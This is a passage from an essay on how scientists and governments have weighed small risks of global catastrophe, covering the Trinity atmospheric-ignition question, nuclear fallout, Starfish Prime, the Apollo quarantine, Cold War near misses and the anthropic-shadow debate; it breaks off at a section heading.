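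Wiescher and Langanke partly side with Teller. They point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not yet call ignition impossible. But even on this account, the project's leaders did not think they were running a serious risk of destroying the world. They had investigated the warning and stopped believing it. Trinity is therefore poor evidence that scientists will knowingly run a substantial risk of extinction, though the project's scientists did keep building the bomb while they were checking.

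The test's organizers knew the explosion would produce fallout, and the Army had soldiers and trucks ready to evacuate towns downwind. But because the test was secret, the Army told residents nothing beforehand, and fallout landed on ranches and homes.

### Compton's three in a million

Hendrycks and colleagues want AI developers to stay near a figure that comes from "The Bomb—The End of the World?", a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Buck wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporizing the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less.

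Some press reports, including Horgan's and a 2025 news story, *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, give the figure as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. This is almost certainly a mistake. Today I Found Out quotes Buck's sentence, which says "three in one million". Bethe also wrote of "three parts in a million" when he answered H. C. Dudley, a radiation physicist who had revived the story in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975.

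Compton may never have named a figure at all. Many of his quotations in Buck's article repeat his memoir almost word for word, and Nautilus questions how much of the interview took place. Bethe thought Buck had completely misunderstood Compton. The surviving calculations give another reason for doubt. They compare the energy that burning air would gain with the energy it would lose, and there is no obvious way to turn that ratio into a probability of three in a million.

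Compton's attitude is better attested than his number. In both the memoir and the article, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. That is the reverse of "Better dead than Red". The earlier inequality, *p* < *qL* / *D*, shows roughly how far apart the two positions are. If giving up the bomb would have raised Germany's chance of winning by ten percentage points, a limit of three in a million implies that Compton thought extinction about 33,000 times as bad as a German victory. The slogan implies that extinction is no worse than an enemy victory.

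### How the 1946 report ruled out ignition

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin set out the physics in a secret report of August 1946, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, usually called LA-602. They finished it 13 months after Trinity, so it is not proof of what anyone knew on the morning of the test, though the wartime reasoning was probably similar.

A fire can spread only if the burning region produces energy faster than it loses it, so the report compares the two rates at every temperature that might matter.

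1. **The gain.** The most dangerous reaction is one in which two nitrogen nuclei form magnesium and throw out a helium nucleus, known as an alpha particle. The authors assumed that every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), about as much as this reaction could yield. Since they had no measurements of how often colliding nuclei fuse, they assumed that nuclei with enough energy to overcome their electrical repulsion fused every time they touched.

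2. **The loss.** In air this hot, the electrons have come loose from their atoms. When they swerve past nuclei they give off X-rays, and the X-rays escape because air is transparent to them. The nuclei get the energy from fusion first and pass it to the electrons only gradually, so the electrons stay cooler and radiate less. The authors allowed for this, too.

3. **The safety factor.** Dividing the loss by the gain gives what they called the safety factor. Below 1, the fire would grow. At lower temperatures the factor is very large, but it falls to about 1.6 just above 10 MeV, which is more than 100 billion degrees.

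The thin margin of 1.6 was the only feature of the result that the authors called disquieting. They had calculated it by deliberately exaggerating the danger wherever they were unsure, and it applies at a temperature that no bomb could produce in enough air. An alpha particle travels about 57 meters through air before it stops, so in a much smaller fireball most of these particles would carry their energy out of the hot region. To heat a sphere with a 57-meter radius to 10 MeV, a bomb would have to fission about 1.5 million kilograms of uranium or plutonium, even if all of its energy went into heating the air, and the authors thought that at most about 1 percent would.

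The Trinity bomb fissioned roughly one kilogram of material, so it was too weak by a factor of about 150 million. A hydrogen bomb might waste less of its energy as radiation, but even one that wasted none would need a yield of about 26,000 megatons, some 500 times that of the largest bomb ever tested. In a fireball of that size, X-rays on their way out would also collide with hot electrons and carry off more energy, which raises the safety factor further.

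The report ends by acknowledging that it could not exclude "some other less simple mode of burning". It adds that even a reaction that died out within a few hundred meters might shake the ground and contaminate the atmosphere badly enough to cause a worldwide catastrophe. It calls for more work because the argument was complicated and had little experimental support.

In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nuclei such as nitrogen and oxygen fuse. According to Wiescher and Langanke, nobody told Alexander Zucker, one of the experimenters, what the measurements were for. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less often than LA-602 had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, of the Livermore weapons laboratory, showed that neither the air nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. They calculated that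 the sea would need about 20 times as much deuterium as it has, and a bomb of 20 million megatons to set it off.

### Bridgman's objection

In March 1946, five months before LA-602, the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe about the coming tests at Bikini. One would be underwater, and he feared that the explosion might ignite the sea. Bridgman studied matter at high pressures and admitted that he knew little about nuclear physics. But he thought nobody had enough imagination to foresee everything that might happen in wholly new territory, and the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak to an outsider.

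He also worried that the public might turn against science in general if it learned that scientists had relied on a flimsy argument. Los Alamos forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, but there is no clear sign that it changed anything, and the underwater test took place that July. By then the question was no longer secret. Bethe published an article about it in the *Bulletin* the same week, and *Time* reported his assurance to a Senate committee that bombs were extremely unlikely to ignite the atmosphere or the sea. The public could therefore discuss the danger before the Bikini tests, which had not been possible before Trinity.

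Bridgman was wrong about the sea, but his objection doesn't depend on his being right about it, because an argument that a disaster is nearly impossible can still contain a mistake.

### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, turned this thought into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and let *A* mean that the argument for safety is sound. A safety report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The chance that matters to everyone else is

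P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a one in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, we still think a catastrophe unlikely, and put the chance at one in 1,000. The chance that the argument is flawed and a catastrophe happens is then one in a million. The total risk is just over that, about a thousand times the report's estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

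If a calculation shows no risk at all, as Bethe's did, the first half of the formula is zero. The table shows the second half.

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Disaster 1 in 10 if flawed | Disaster 1 in 100 if flawed | Disaster 1 in 1,000 if flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 million |

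Only three of the nine results are below Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, so anyone who wanted to keep to that limit would have needed great confidence in both the physicists and the physics.

How much confidence an argument deserves depends on how likely it is to be flawed, and Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into three kinds. The underlying theory may be wrong, the model may leave out something important, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Their main example of a bad model is the one used for Castle Bravo, which neglected lithium-7. They cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every biomedical journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospitals get between 1 and 2 percent of drug doses wrong, even though lives depend on the calculations. Physicists are presumably more careful, but their error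 rate is probably not many orders of magnitude lower.

The formula also applies to a later scare. In 1999 critics worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator on Long Island, might create an exotic form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into the same matter. One influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year of operation. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a one in 10,000 chance of error at each step would make the chance of a flaw somewhere about 0.3 percent. In 2005, after the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the argument did have a flaw, because it relied too heavily on the fact that the Earth still exists. Their corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion per year, but nobody knew that when the collider started.

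Some physicists have given much lower estimates of the risk. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that one who worked on collider safety spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Such a figure holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and people make mistakes in their arguments far more often than that.

One objection to this reasoning is that if any argument might be flawed, perhaps nobody may even drop a pencil. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism connects a dropped pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to be fatal and the two possibilities cancel out. That reply did not apply to Trinity, because Teller had named a mechanism. When a calculated risk is close to zero, doubt about the calculation can raise the estimate much more than lower it, because there is almost no room below. Even if there were a 90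 percent chance that their own argument is wrong, Ord and colleagues calculate, the risk that the report put at one in a billion should still be put at about one in 10 million.

A second argument that doesn't depend on the first does reduce the leftover risk. LA-602 gave two arguments. Even if air could burn at 10 MeV, a bomb could not heat enough of it, and even if a bomb could, the air would lose energy faster than it gained it. If each argument had an independent one in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both were wrong would be one in a million. They were not fully independent, since the same few people made both and relied on the same theory. From my reading of the physics, I think that the risk looked well under three in a million to anyone who understood both arguments, but that Bethe claimed more than he could have known in July 1945 when he later called it "simply impossible".

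The Space Shuttle shows how far an official figure can be from the real risk. After *Challenger* exploded in 1986, killing its crew of seven, NASA managers told investigators that they aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000. Engineers thought the risk was about one in 100 (Price 2023, *Big Bang, Low Bar*). By the end of the program, NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about one in 70. The managers had not knowingly accepted that risk, because they did not believe it was so high. For a technology that might kill everyone, Price suggests a very crude upper limit equal to the accident rate of commercial aviation, roughly one in 10 million flights, which is 30 times stricter than Compton's limit.

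### Fallout over the whole world

Atmospheric ignition had a remote chance of killing everyone, whereas fallout was nearly certain to do a tiny amount of harm to each person. A large bomb exploded in the air lifts radioactive particles into the stratosphere, where winds spread them around the globe before they come down over months or years. The two products that matter most over the long run are strontium-90 and carbon-14. Strontium-90 behaves like calcium, so it gets into milk and then into bones. Carbon-14 forms when neutrons from the bomb hit nitrogen, and it enters every living thing. Its concentration in the atmosphere had roughly doubled by the 1960s, according to Wiescher and Langanke.

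The weapons laboratories studied the danger early. *Radioactive Pollution of the Earth's Atmosphere* (Reines, 1947), a classified Los Alamos report, estimated how many atomic bombs it would take to cause such pollution. From 1953 the Atomic Energy Commission ran Project Sunshine, which measured strontium-90 around the world. Its researchers collected bones from the dead, including stillborn babies, often without asking the families.

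Officials told the public much less, at least until Bravo made the subject unavoidable, and then they mostly offered reassurance. The Saturday Evening Post's *Nuclear Fallout* (2019) describes a 1959 article in the magazine that contradicted years of military assurances. The article reported that fallout was twice as thick over the Northern Hemisphere as over the Southern, and that every living creature had some radioactive strontium in its body.

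Estimates of deaths from fallout vary enormously because they multiply a very small risk by a very large number of people. If fallout gives each of 3 billion people a one in 10,000 chance of a fatal cancer, about 300,000 will die, but doctors will be unable to identify which cancers it caused. In 1958 Andrei Sakharov, the Soviet hydrogen bomb designer, estimated about 10,000 eventual victims for each megaton exploded in the atmosphere. In 1991 International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War put the total from all atmospheric tests at 430,000 cancer deaths by the year 2000 and 2.4 million in the long run. These figures assume that harm is proportional to dose even at the lowest doses, which scientists still dispute. If very low doses do less harm than this, the true number could be far lower.

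President Kennedy openly accepted the risk that atmospheric nuclear tests posed to the health of people in every country. When he announced in March 1962 that the United States would resume the tests, he said he regretted that even one more person's health might suffer, but he weighed that against the hundreds of millions of lives he thought would be in danger if the country fell behind in nuclear weapons.

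Fear after the Cuban missile crisis and protests against fallout both helped bring about the test ban treaty of August 1963. The treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it restricted the American, British and Soviet governments less than it may seem, because they could still test underground and did so for decades. France and China did not sign, and China kept testing in the atmosphere until 1980.

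So governments accepted global risks as well as local ones. Fallout spread worldwide, and if the higher estimates are right, it killed many times more people than the accidents at Mayak, Windscale and Sverdlovsk combined. But it did not put civilization at risk. Even 2.4 million deaths, spread over many generations, would equal less than a thousandth of the world's population in 1963.

Compton supposedly refused to accept a three in a million chance of killing everyone. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so that risk amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. By Sakharov's estimate, a single one-megaton test would cause more, and the nuclear powers exploded over 400 megatons in the atmosphere. A government that counted only expected deaths among the living would therefore have judged ordinary testing hundreds of times worse than Compton's gamble. He evidently cared about something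 else as well, probably that extinction would prevent future generations from existing.

### Starfish Prime

On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 kilometers above the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. Four years earlier, the physicist James Van Allen had discovered belts of charged particles trapped in space by the Earth's magnetic field, and smaller American explosions had since shown that a bomb could add more. The government announced the test in advance, and several astronomers, including Bernard Lovell in Britain, protested that nobody had the right to disturb the space around the Earth without consulting the rest of the world.

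The Kennedy administration asked scientists how the test would affect the Van Allen radiation belts, and they predicted that any effect would be small and short-lived. Kennedy told reporters that James Van Allen, who had discovered the belts, did not expect the test to affect them.

They were wrong, because the explosion created an intense new belt of electrons, some of which lasted for years. It damaged or destroyed at least six satellites, including Britain's first, Ariel 1, and the communications satellite Telstar, which was launched the day after the test. A pulse of radio energy also put out streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometers away. The administration canceled a test planned for a greater height, partly to protect satellites and astronauts, but both superpowers exploded more bombs at high altitude that fall.

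Bridgman's worry came true here on a small scale. The officials knew about the danger, had experts study it, told the public and went ahead, and the experts' model turned out to be wrong, though nobody died. The episode would count as a gamble with civilization only if a serious scientist had expected something much worse than a few ruined satellites, but the protesters were mainly concerned about research and about who was entitled to decide. Still, the explosion damaged other countries' property in orbit, and nobody noticed the error until afterward, when it was too late to correct it.

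### Germs from the Moon

The Apollo program is a better counterexample to the view that nobody knowingly risked a global catastrophe. In the early 1960s most biologists thought microbes on the Moon were very unlikely, but they could not rule them out. If life on Earth had no defenses against a lunar microbe, it might spread without limit. In 1964 a National Academy of Sciences conference recommended a quarantine for returning astronauts, and NASA built a laboratory in Houston to isolate the crews and the rocks they brought back.

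The historian Dagomar Degroot, who studied the archives for a 2023 article in the journal *Isis*, found that officials knew the quarantine would probably not contain a lunar microbe. The weakest point came right after splashdown. The safest plan would have been to keep the capsule shut and lift it onto the recovery ship with the astronauts inside, but NASA thought that hoisting it might injure them. Instead, when Apollo 11 landed in the Pacific in July 1969, the capsule's vents let out cabin air, and a swimmer opened the hatch to hand the crew their isolation suits. The laboratory also had leaks. Equipment cracked or flooded, and 24 workers came into contact with lunar material and had to go into quarantine.

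NASA disclosed the danger but not how poor the protection was. Television viewers saw President Nixon greet the astronauts through the window of a sealed trailer, which suggested that the government had the danger under control. Degroot concludes that the quarantine looked successful only because there was nothing to contain.

Officials had discussed the possible harm and decided to go ahead with containment they expected to leak. They thought the chance of lunar life was tiny, so the episode shows that they tolerated a very small risk of catastrophe, not that they would have tolerated a risk of 1 or 10 percent. But they did not reduce the risk as much as they could have. Better containment would have taken time, and Kennedy had promised to put a man on the Moon by the end of the decade.

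The most telling case is NASA's choice at splashdown to open the capsule's hatch at sea rather than hoist the capsule with the astronauts inside. Suppose, to invent some numbers, that hoisting it had a one in 1,000 chance of killing all three astronauts, or 0.003 expected deaths. Suppose also that opening the hatch at sea added a one in a billion chance of a plague that would kill half of the 3.6 billion people then alive. That is 1.8 expected deaths, 600 times as many. NASA's planners may have thought the plague far less likely than this, and if they put it below about one in 600 billion, they chose correctly. Degroot's simpler explanation is that they focused on the likely danger to three men they knew and set aside the unlikely danger to everyone else.

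## What survivors can learn from near misses

Nuclear deterrence, like the Apollo quarantine, may look more successful than it was. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but several times officers thought an attack had begun or might be coming. People still argue over whether safeguards or luck prevented retaliation.

### Six alarms

On October 27, 1962, the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped practice depth charges to make a Soviet submarine, B-59, surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear weapon. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the British institute Chatham House, explains that if the captain came under fire on the surface and two other senior officers agreed, his orders allowed him to fire a nuclear torpedo without asking Moscow.

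That night B-59's batteries ran down and it surfaced among the American ships. A patrol plane flew low overhead with its searchlight on and fired its guns alongside the submarine. The National Security Archive (2022) used Soviet officers' recollections to reconstruct what happened next. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought the war had started, ordered an emergency dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer was blocking the narrow way down from the bridge. Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, was still on the bridge and saw that the Americans were signaling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

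Other alarms began with machines. On November 9, 1979, NORAD, the American command that watches for missile attacks, received warning of a Soviet strike because someone had left an exercise tape in the system. The staff checked a separate set of radars, which had detected nothing. On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip caused another false alarm. According to Lewis and colleagues, a general telephoned President Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, at 2:26 in the morning to report 220 Soviet missiles on their way, then called again to correct the number to 2,200. Brzezinski was about a minute from telling Carter when he learned in a third call that no other warning system had detected the missiles.

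Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, who was covering a supervisor's shift, was supposed to pass the warning up at once, because the leadership would have only eight to ten minutes to respond. But he expected a real first strike to use far more than five missiles, and the system could not detect their trails. He reported a false alarm, then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. Reflected sunlight had probably triggered the alarm.

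Six weeks later NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise in which its headquarters practiced releasing nuclear weapons. Soviet intelligence had been looking for signs of a surprise attack for at least two years, and Soviet planners thought an exercise would be good cover for one. Soviet air forces in Eastern Europe raised their alert level. The exercise ended on November 11 and the fear passed. It is not clear how far up the Soviet command the fear went, and a general who worked on the Soviet General Staff later said that nobody there had believed in an immediate attack.

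On January 25, 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rise from Norway that looked like an American submarine-launched missile. Scientists had launched it to study the northern lights. Norway had written to Russia about the launch a month earlier, but the message apparently never reached the radar station. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase for authorizing a nuclear strike, and he spent several minutes on the telephone with a general until they could see that the rocket would land outside Russia.

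### Luck or safeguards

Lewis and colleagues conclude that the world has been lucky. In their view, individuals repeatedly prevented disaster by using their own judgment, often against the rules, and nobody can count on the next person to do the same. One of them, Benoît Pelopidas, argues in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017) that governments have failed to learn from past crises and are too confident that they can control future ones.

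Tertrais (2017) disagrees in *“On the brink”—really?*. He examined 37 alleged nuclear crises and 12 technical incidents and found that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge of the weapons had been careful, and that none of the incidents had come very close to nuclear war. The historian Francis Gavin is also skeptical, and suggests in *How Dangerous?* (2020) that there has arguably been no real threat of thermonuclear war since the Cuban missile crisis.

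The two camps agree on most of the facts, including that people behaved prudently, but they disagree about whether anyone was justified in expecting them to. One way to approach this is to ask whether each incident was stopped by something designed to stop it. In 1979, 1980 and 1995 it mostly was, because other sensors or further tracking exposed the mistake, as they were meant to. The B-59 case is mixed. The requirement that three officers agree was a safeguard, but the other submarines in the group needed only two, and Arkhipov could have sailed on any of them. It was also by chance that a signals officer got in the way.

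Petrov's case is hard to classify. He broke the rules, but Lewis and colleagues admit that someone higher up might have come to the same conclusion if he had obeyed.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, had a code for warning that a Soviet attack was imminent. He was to telephone twice, a minute apart, and blow three short breaths each time. In November 1962, after his arrest, both his British and his American contacts received the calls. Gervase Cowell, the head of British intelligence in Moscow, guessed correctly that the Soviets had caught Penkovsky and broken his code, so he did not report the warning, which was against the rules. The American contact reported it, as the rules required, and his superiors made further checks. The worst result was that the Soviet Union caught and expelled an American diplomat. Cowell's disobedience was wise but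 turned out to be unnecessary, which is a point in Tertrais's favor.

But a perfect record does not prove that the risk was small. Suppose that all 49 of Tertrais's cases were real tests and that people passed every one. A common rule dating back to the mathematician Laplace estimates the chance of something that has never happened by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. That would put the chance of failing the next test at 1 in 51, or about 2 percent. Even if the true risk had been 6 percent each time, people would have had about a 5 percent chance of passing all 49. Tertrais therefore needs the details of the cases, not just their outcomes, to show that none was a close call.

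### What is missing from the record

Three things distort what we can learn from near misses: governments keep their archives closed, hindsight affects which events people call near misses, and a large enough catastrophe would leave no one to study it.

The B-59 incident shows how much secrecy can hide. The submarine commanders left it out of the report they drafted in December 1962 and tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years. Arkhipov gave his only known public account in 1997, in response to a newspaper article. He described the plane and the searchlights but not his own part, and he avoided saying that Savitsky had called for a nuclear weapon.

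Accounts of what happened on B-59 still conflict. Peace News, a British campaign newspaper, reports that according to three other officers, Savitsky had earlier ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo while B-59 was still underwater, then changed his mind. It also says the submarine had received the American message explaining the practice depth charges, whereas Lewis and colleagues say no submarine commander was told. Lewis and colleagues also differ from the National Security Archive on whether B-59 carried three nuclear torpedoes or one.

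Information about Able Archer also came out slowly. In 1990 a board that advised the American president on intelligence secretly concluded that the Soviet fear had probably been real, but the government did not release its report until 2015. Close calls can be hard to spot even in released files. A comment on the forum post *The chance of accidental nuclear war has been going down* points out that declassifying documents after 25 years is an American rule and that other countries are less transparent. Lewis and colleagues found little public information about incidents in China or North Korea, and they warn against concluding that there were none.

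Newly discovered near misses from the Cold War suggest that alarms were common, but the more of them there were, the less likely it is that a typical one was as dangerous as it seemed. Suppose historians found 100 incidents as serious as the famous ones. If each had carried an independent 10 percent chance of nuclear war, the world would have had about one chance in 38,000 of avoiding war. At 1 percent each, its chance would have been 37 percent.

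Hindsight causes a different problem, because calling an event a near miss requires imagining how else it might have ended. Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate about what counts as a near miss and whether particular cases were close. The judgment depends largely on which detail one imagines changing. If Petrov had reported the alarm as a real attack, several other people would still have had to make mistakes before anyone fired, though fewer mistakes would have been enough if the Soviet leaders had also been expecting an attack that week.

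Writers prefer cases with a hero and a single moment of decision, so they may exaggerate the danger of those cases and overlook duller ones, such as a series of small failures that nobody connected. Skeptics, who know that every case ended safely, are tempted to understate the danger by treating whatever happened last as a safeguard that would always have worked.

### The anthropic shadow

*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes a gap in the record that opening the archives could not fill. It deals mainly with natural disasters, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions. If an asteroid 100 kilometers wide had hit the Earth in the last million years, nobody would exist to find the crater. The paper argues that the absence of such craters is therefore little evidence of how often such asteroids hit. An estimate based on the known craters will be too low.

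Their simplest model has a single possible catastrophe. Let *P* be the chance that it happens and *Q* the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone who could have studied it. (Ćirković and colleagues use *Q* for the chance of survival instead.) Among the worlds that still have observers, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

*P*(1 − *Q*) / (1 − *PQ*).

Suppose there are 1,000 worlds, *P* is one half and *Q* is 90 percent. The catastrophe strikes 500 worlds and leaves nobody alive in 450 of them. Of the 550 worlds that still have observers, only 50, or about 9 percent, have the catastrophe in their past. The true chance, 50 percent, is 5.5 times as high. The table gives results for other values.

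| Chance that the catastrophe kills every observer | Survivors who find it in their past, if its true chance is 50% | Survivors who find it in their past, if its true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 9.5% |
| 50% | 33% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9% | 1.1% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

The anthropic shadow is large only for catastrophes that would leave almost nobody alive. Nuclear war probably isn't one of them. Even the 5 billion deaths projected by a recent study would leave about 3 billion people, some of whom would surely write about the war. Suppose a nuclear war had a 50 percent chance of happening and, if it happened, a 5 percent chance of killing everyone. Survivors would then have about a 49 percent chance of finding a war in their history, which is almost the same as the actual risk. So we can't explain the lack of a nuclear war in our own history by saying that nobody would have been left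 to record it.

A defender of the anthropic shadow could count people instead of worlds. A war that killed 5 billion of 8 billion people would remove 63 percent of the people who might later ask the question. If such a war had an even chance of happening, only about 27 percent of the people alive afterward, across all the worlds, would live in one where it had happened. That effect is much bigger, but it is debatable whether people should be counted this way. Ćirković and colleagues do not apply their model to the Cold War, and they say it is generally difficult to learn about man-made dangers from the deep past.

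### The case against the shadow

The Oxford philosopher Teruji Thomas accepts this arithmetic but denies that it makes the historical record misleading. In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), he argues that what we should believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it does not matter in itself that we could not have had different evidence.

He gives the example of a woman who fishes in a pond with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only fish longer than six inches. Normally her catch would be weak evidence about whether the pond has smaller fish. But suppose she knows that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond. Then the size of the holes is good evidence that there are no smaller fish. She could not have caught a smaller fish in either case, so that fact alone does not determine what she should conclude.

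Thomas's main example is about Jack, who lives on Earth, and Jill, who lives on Mars. Earth has had occasional eruptions, each of which could have ended all life there. Jack and Jill both study Earth's geological record to estimate how often eruptions happen. Jill, who is safe on Mars, could have discovered that life on Earth had died out, whereas Jack could not. But they know the same things about the eruptions, so Thomas thinks they should make the same estimate, and that Jack can rely on the observed frequency if Jill can.

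To show that Jill can rely on her count of eruptions, Thomas compares her to a man tossing a coin to find out whether it is fair. His dog sometimes barks when the coin lands heads. If he hadn't seen the tosses, the dog's silence would suggest that there had been few heads. But once he has counted the heads, the silence gives him no further evidence about the coin. Similarly, once Jill knows how many eruptions there were, the fact that none was fatal gives her no further evidence about how often they happen.

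An example with invented numbers shows why the table above doesn't refute him. Suppose each eruption has a 90 percent chance of ending life on Earth. Jack finds one eruption in the last 11 periods and wants to know whether the chance of an eruption in each period is one half or one in 11. Among worlds that survive, a record like his is about four times as likely if the chance is one half. This effect worries Ćirković and colleagues. But life would have had only about a 0.14 percent chance of lasting 11 periods if the chance of an eruption were one half, compared with 39 percent if it were one in 11. Survival therefore favors the lower figure by about 280 to 1. Together, the two effects favor one in 11, the frequency Jack observed, by about 72 to 1.

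Thomas calls leaving out survival a form of base-rate neglect. A doctor makes the same mistake if she looks only at a test result and forgets how common the disease is.

The obvious reply is that Jack should not count his survival as evidence, because he was bound to find himself alive however dangerous the past had been. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall reasoned in roughly this way in a 2019 study of the natural risk of human extinction. Thomas answers that Jack did not know in advance that life on Earth would last. He has to learn it, just as Jill does, and before he knew who he was, he might have turned out to be Jill.

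Thomas admits that his argument depends on a disputed choice about when people should match their beliefs to known chances. Suppose someone starts out not knowing which person in the world she is. Learning that she is one particular person then makes worlds with fewer people more likely, just as drawing the ticket numbered 7 suggests a small raffle. On this view, the number of people a catastrophe would prevent from existing could affect her estimate after all. Thomas thinks we shouldn't have to solve this puzzle before reasoning about ordinary coins, which seems right. But the puzzle is still open, so his conclusion is less certain than the arithmetic.

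The dispute matters little for nuclear war if we count worlds, because both sides would put the figure in the example above close to 50 percent. It matters more for a danger like atmospheric ignition, which would have left no survivors. Even there, surviving a single test is weak evidence that ignition was impossible. Survival was certain if it was impossible and 90 percent likely if the risk was one in 10, a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1.

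### What survival tells us

If we may count survival as evidence, we can calculate how strong it is. In the earlier example of ten crises, each carried an independent 10 percent risk of nuclear war, so the chance of getting through all ten was about 35 percent. If each carried a 1 percent risk instead, the chance would be about 90 percent. Survival therefore favors the 1 percent estimate by about 2.6 to 1. Someone who had thought the two estimates equally likely should now assign a probability of about 72 percent to the 1 percent estimate.

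Surviving a series of near misses is much better evidence against very high estimates of the risk in each one than against low estimates. If ten incidents each had a 25 percent chance of ending in war, the chance of getting through all of them was only about 6 percent, so anyone who thinks most of the famous near misses were that dangerous should probably reconsider. But survival can hardly distinguish between small risks. The chance of getting through all ten is about 90 percent if the risk in each was one in 100, and 99 percent if it was one in 1,000.

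The absence of nuclear war since the first Soviet test in 1949 is compatible with a yearly risk that most people would find alarming. Hellman considers 10 percent a year almost surely too high for full-scale nuclear war. At that rate, the chance of getting from 1949 to 2026 without one would have been about one in 3,300. At his own estimate of about 1 percent a year, it would have been 46 percent. At a tenth of a percent, it would have been 93 percent, so survival favors that figure over Hellman's by only 2 to 1.

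These sums assume that the incidents were independent, which they may not have been. Suppose there was a 10 percent chance that the people in charge were nervous enough to start a war at the first false alarm, and a 90 percent chance that no false alarm would ever have led them to start one. Judged beforehand, each of ten incidents would still have carried a 10 percent risk, but the chance of surviving all ten would have been 90 percent, instead of 35 percent if they were independent. The risk would have depended entirely on who was in charge, and once the first alarm had passed without war, the later ones would have been safe.

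### Reckless leaders who got away with it

Surviving the Cold War is weaker evidence about whether its leaders were willing to take great risks than about how dangerous the war was.

Imagine 100 worlds that each go through a Cold War. In half of them the leaders are cautious, and 99 percent of those worlds survive. In the other half the leaders are reckless, and 60 percent survive. That leaves about 50 cautious worlds and 30 reckless ones, so about 38 percent of the survivors had reckless leaders. A historian who knew only that her own world had survived should lower her estimate that its leaders were reckless from 50 percent to about 38 percent. She shouldn't conclude from survival alone that they must have been careful.

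A survivor can judge past risks better by reading the documents. Archives record gambles that succeeded as well as those that failed, which is how we know that Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. If the documents show that a leader knowingly took a one-in-three risk of catastrophe, he was reckless whether or not the catastrophe happened.

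The missing worlds could still mislead her if she used her own leaders to predict how other people, such as AI developers, will behave. Suppose she doesn't know whether half of all people in such positions are reckless or only a tenth, and then learns that her own leaders were cautious. If she counts survival as part of her evidence, as Thomas recommends, the evidence favors a tenth by 1.8 to 1. If she takes survival for granted, it favors a tenth by about 1.5 to 1. The difference is modest because most reckless worlds survived too. If reckless leaders nearly always destroyed their worlds, the difference would be much larger, because almost every surviving historian would find that her leaders had been cautious, however common recklessness was.

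Survivorship bias can largely explain why the Cold War's disasters look mostly local. Historians living in an intact civilization can't have a failed gamble with civilization in their past. The accidents they study will all be smaller, like Castle Bravo, Mayak and Sverdlovsk, even if the same governments also took great risks with humanity and were lucky. The lack of larger disasters is therefore weak evidence that leaders refused to run larger risks. Better evidence comes from the gambles that succeeded and what the people who took them thought the odds were.

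Selection hides very few of those gambles if the risk was tiny. If a million worlds each took a one-in-three chance of destruction, about a third would be destroyed. If each took Compton's supposed limit of three in a million, about three would be destroyed, and the other 999,997 would have the episode in their histories. So if the risk at Trinity was as small as its organizers believed, selection hides very few worlds that took it.

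The organizers might have been wrong about the chance of ignition. If it had really been one half, the test would have destroyed half of the worlds that held it. But the physicists in those worlds would have done the same calculations and reached the same conclusion as those in the surviving worlds, so they would have been unlucky in how the physics turned out rather than more tolerant of risk.

### How near misses make people bolder

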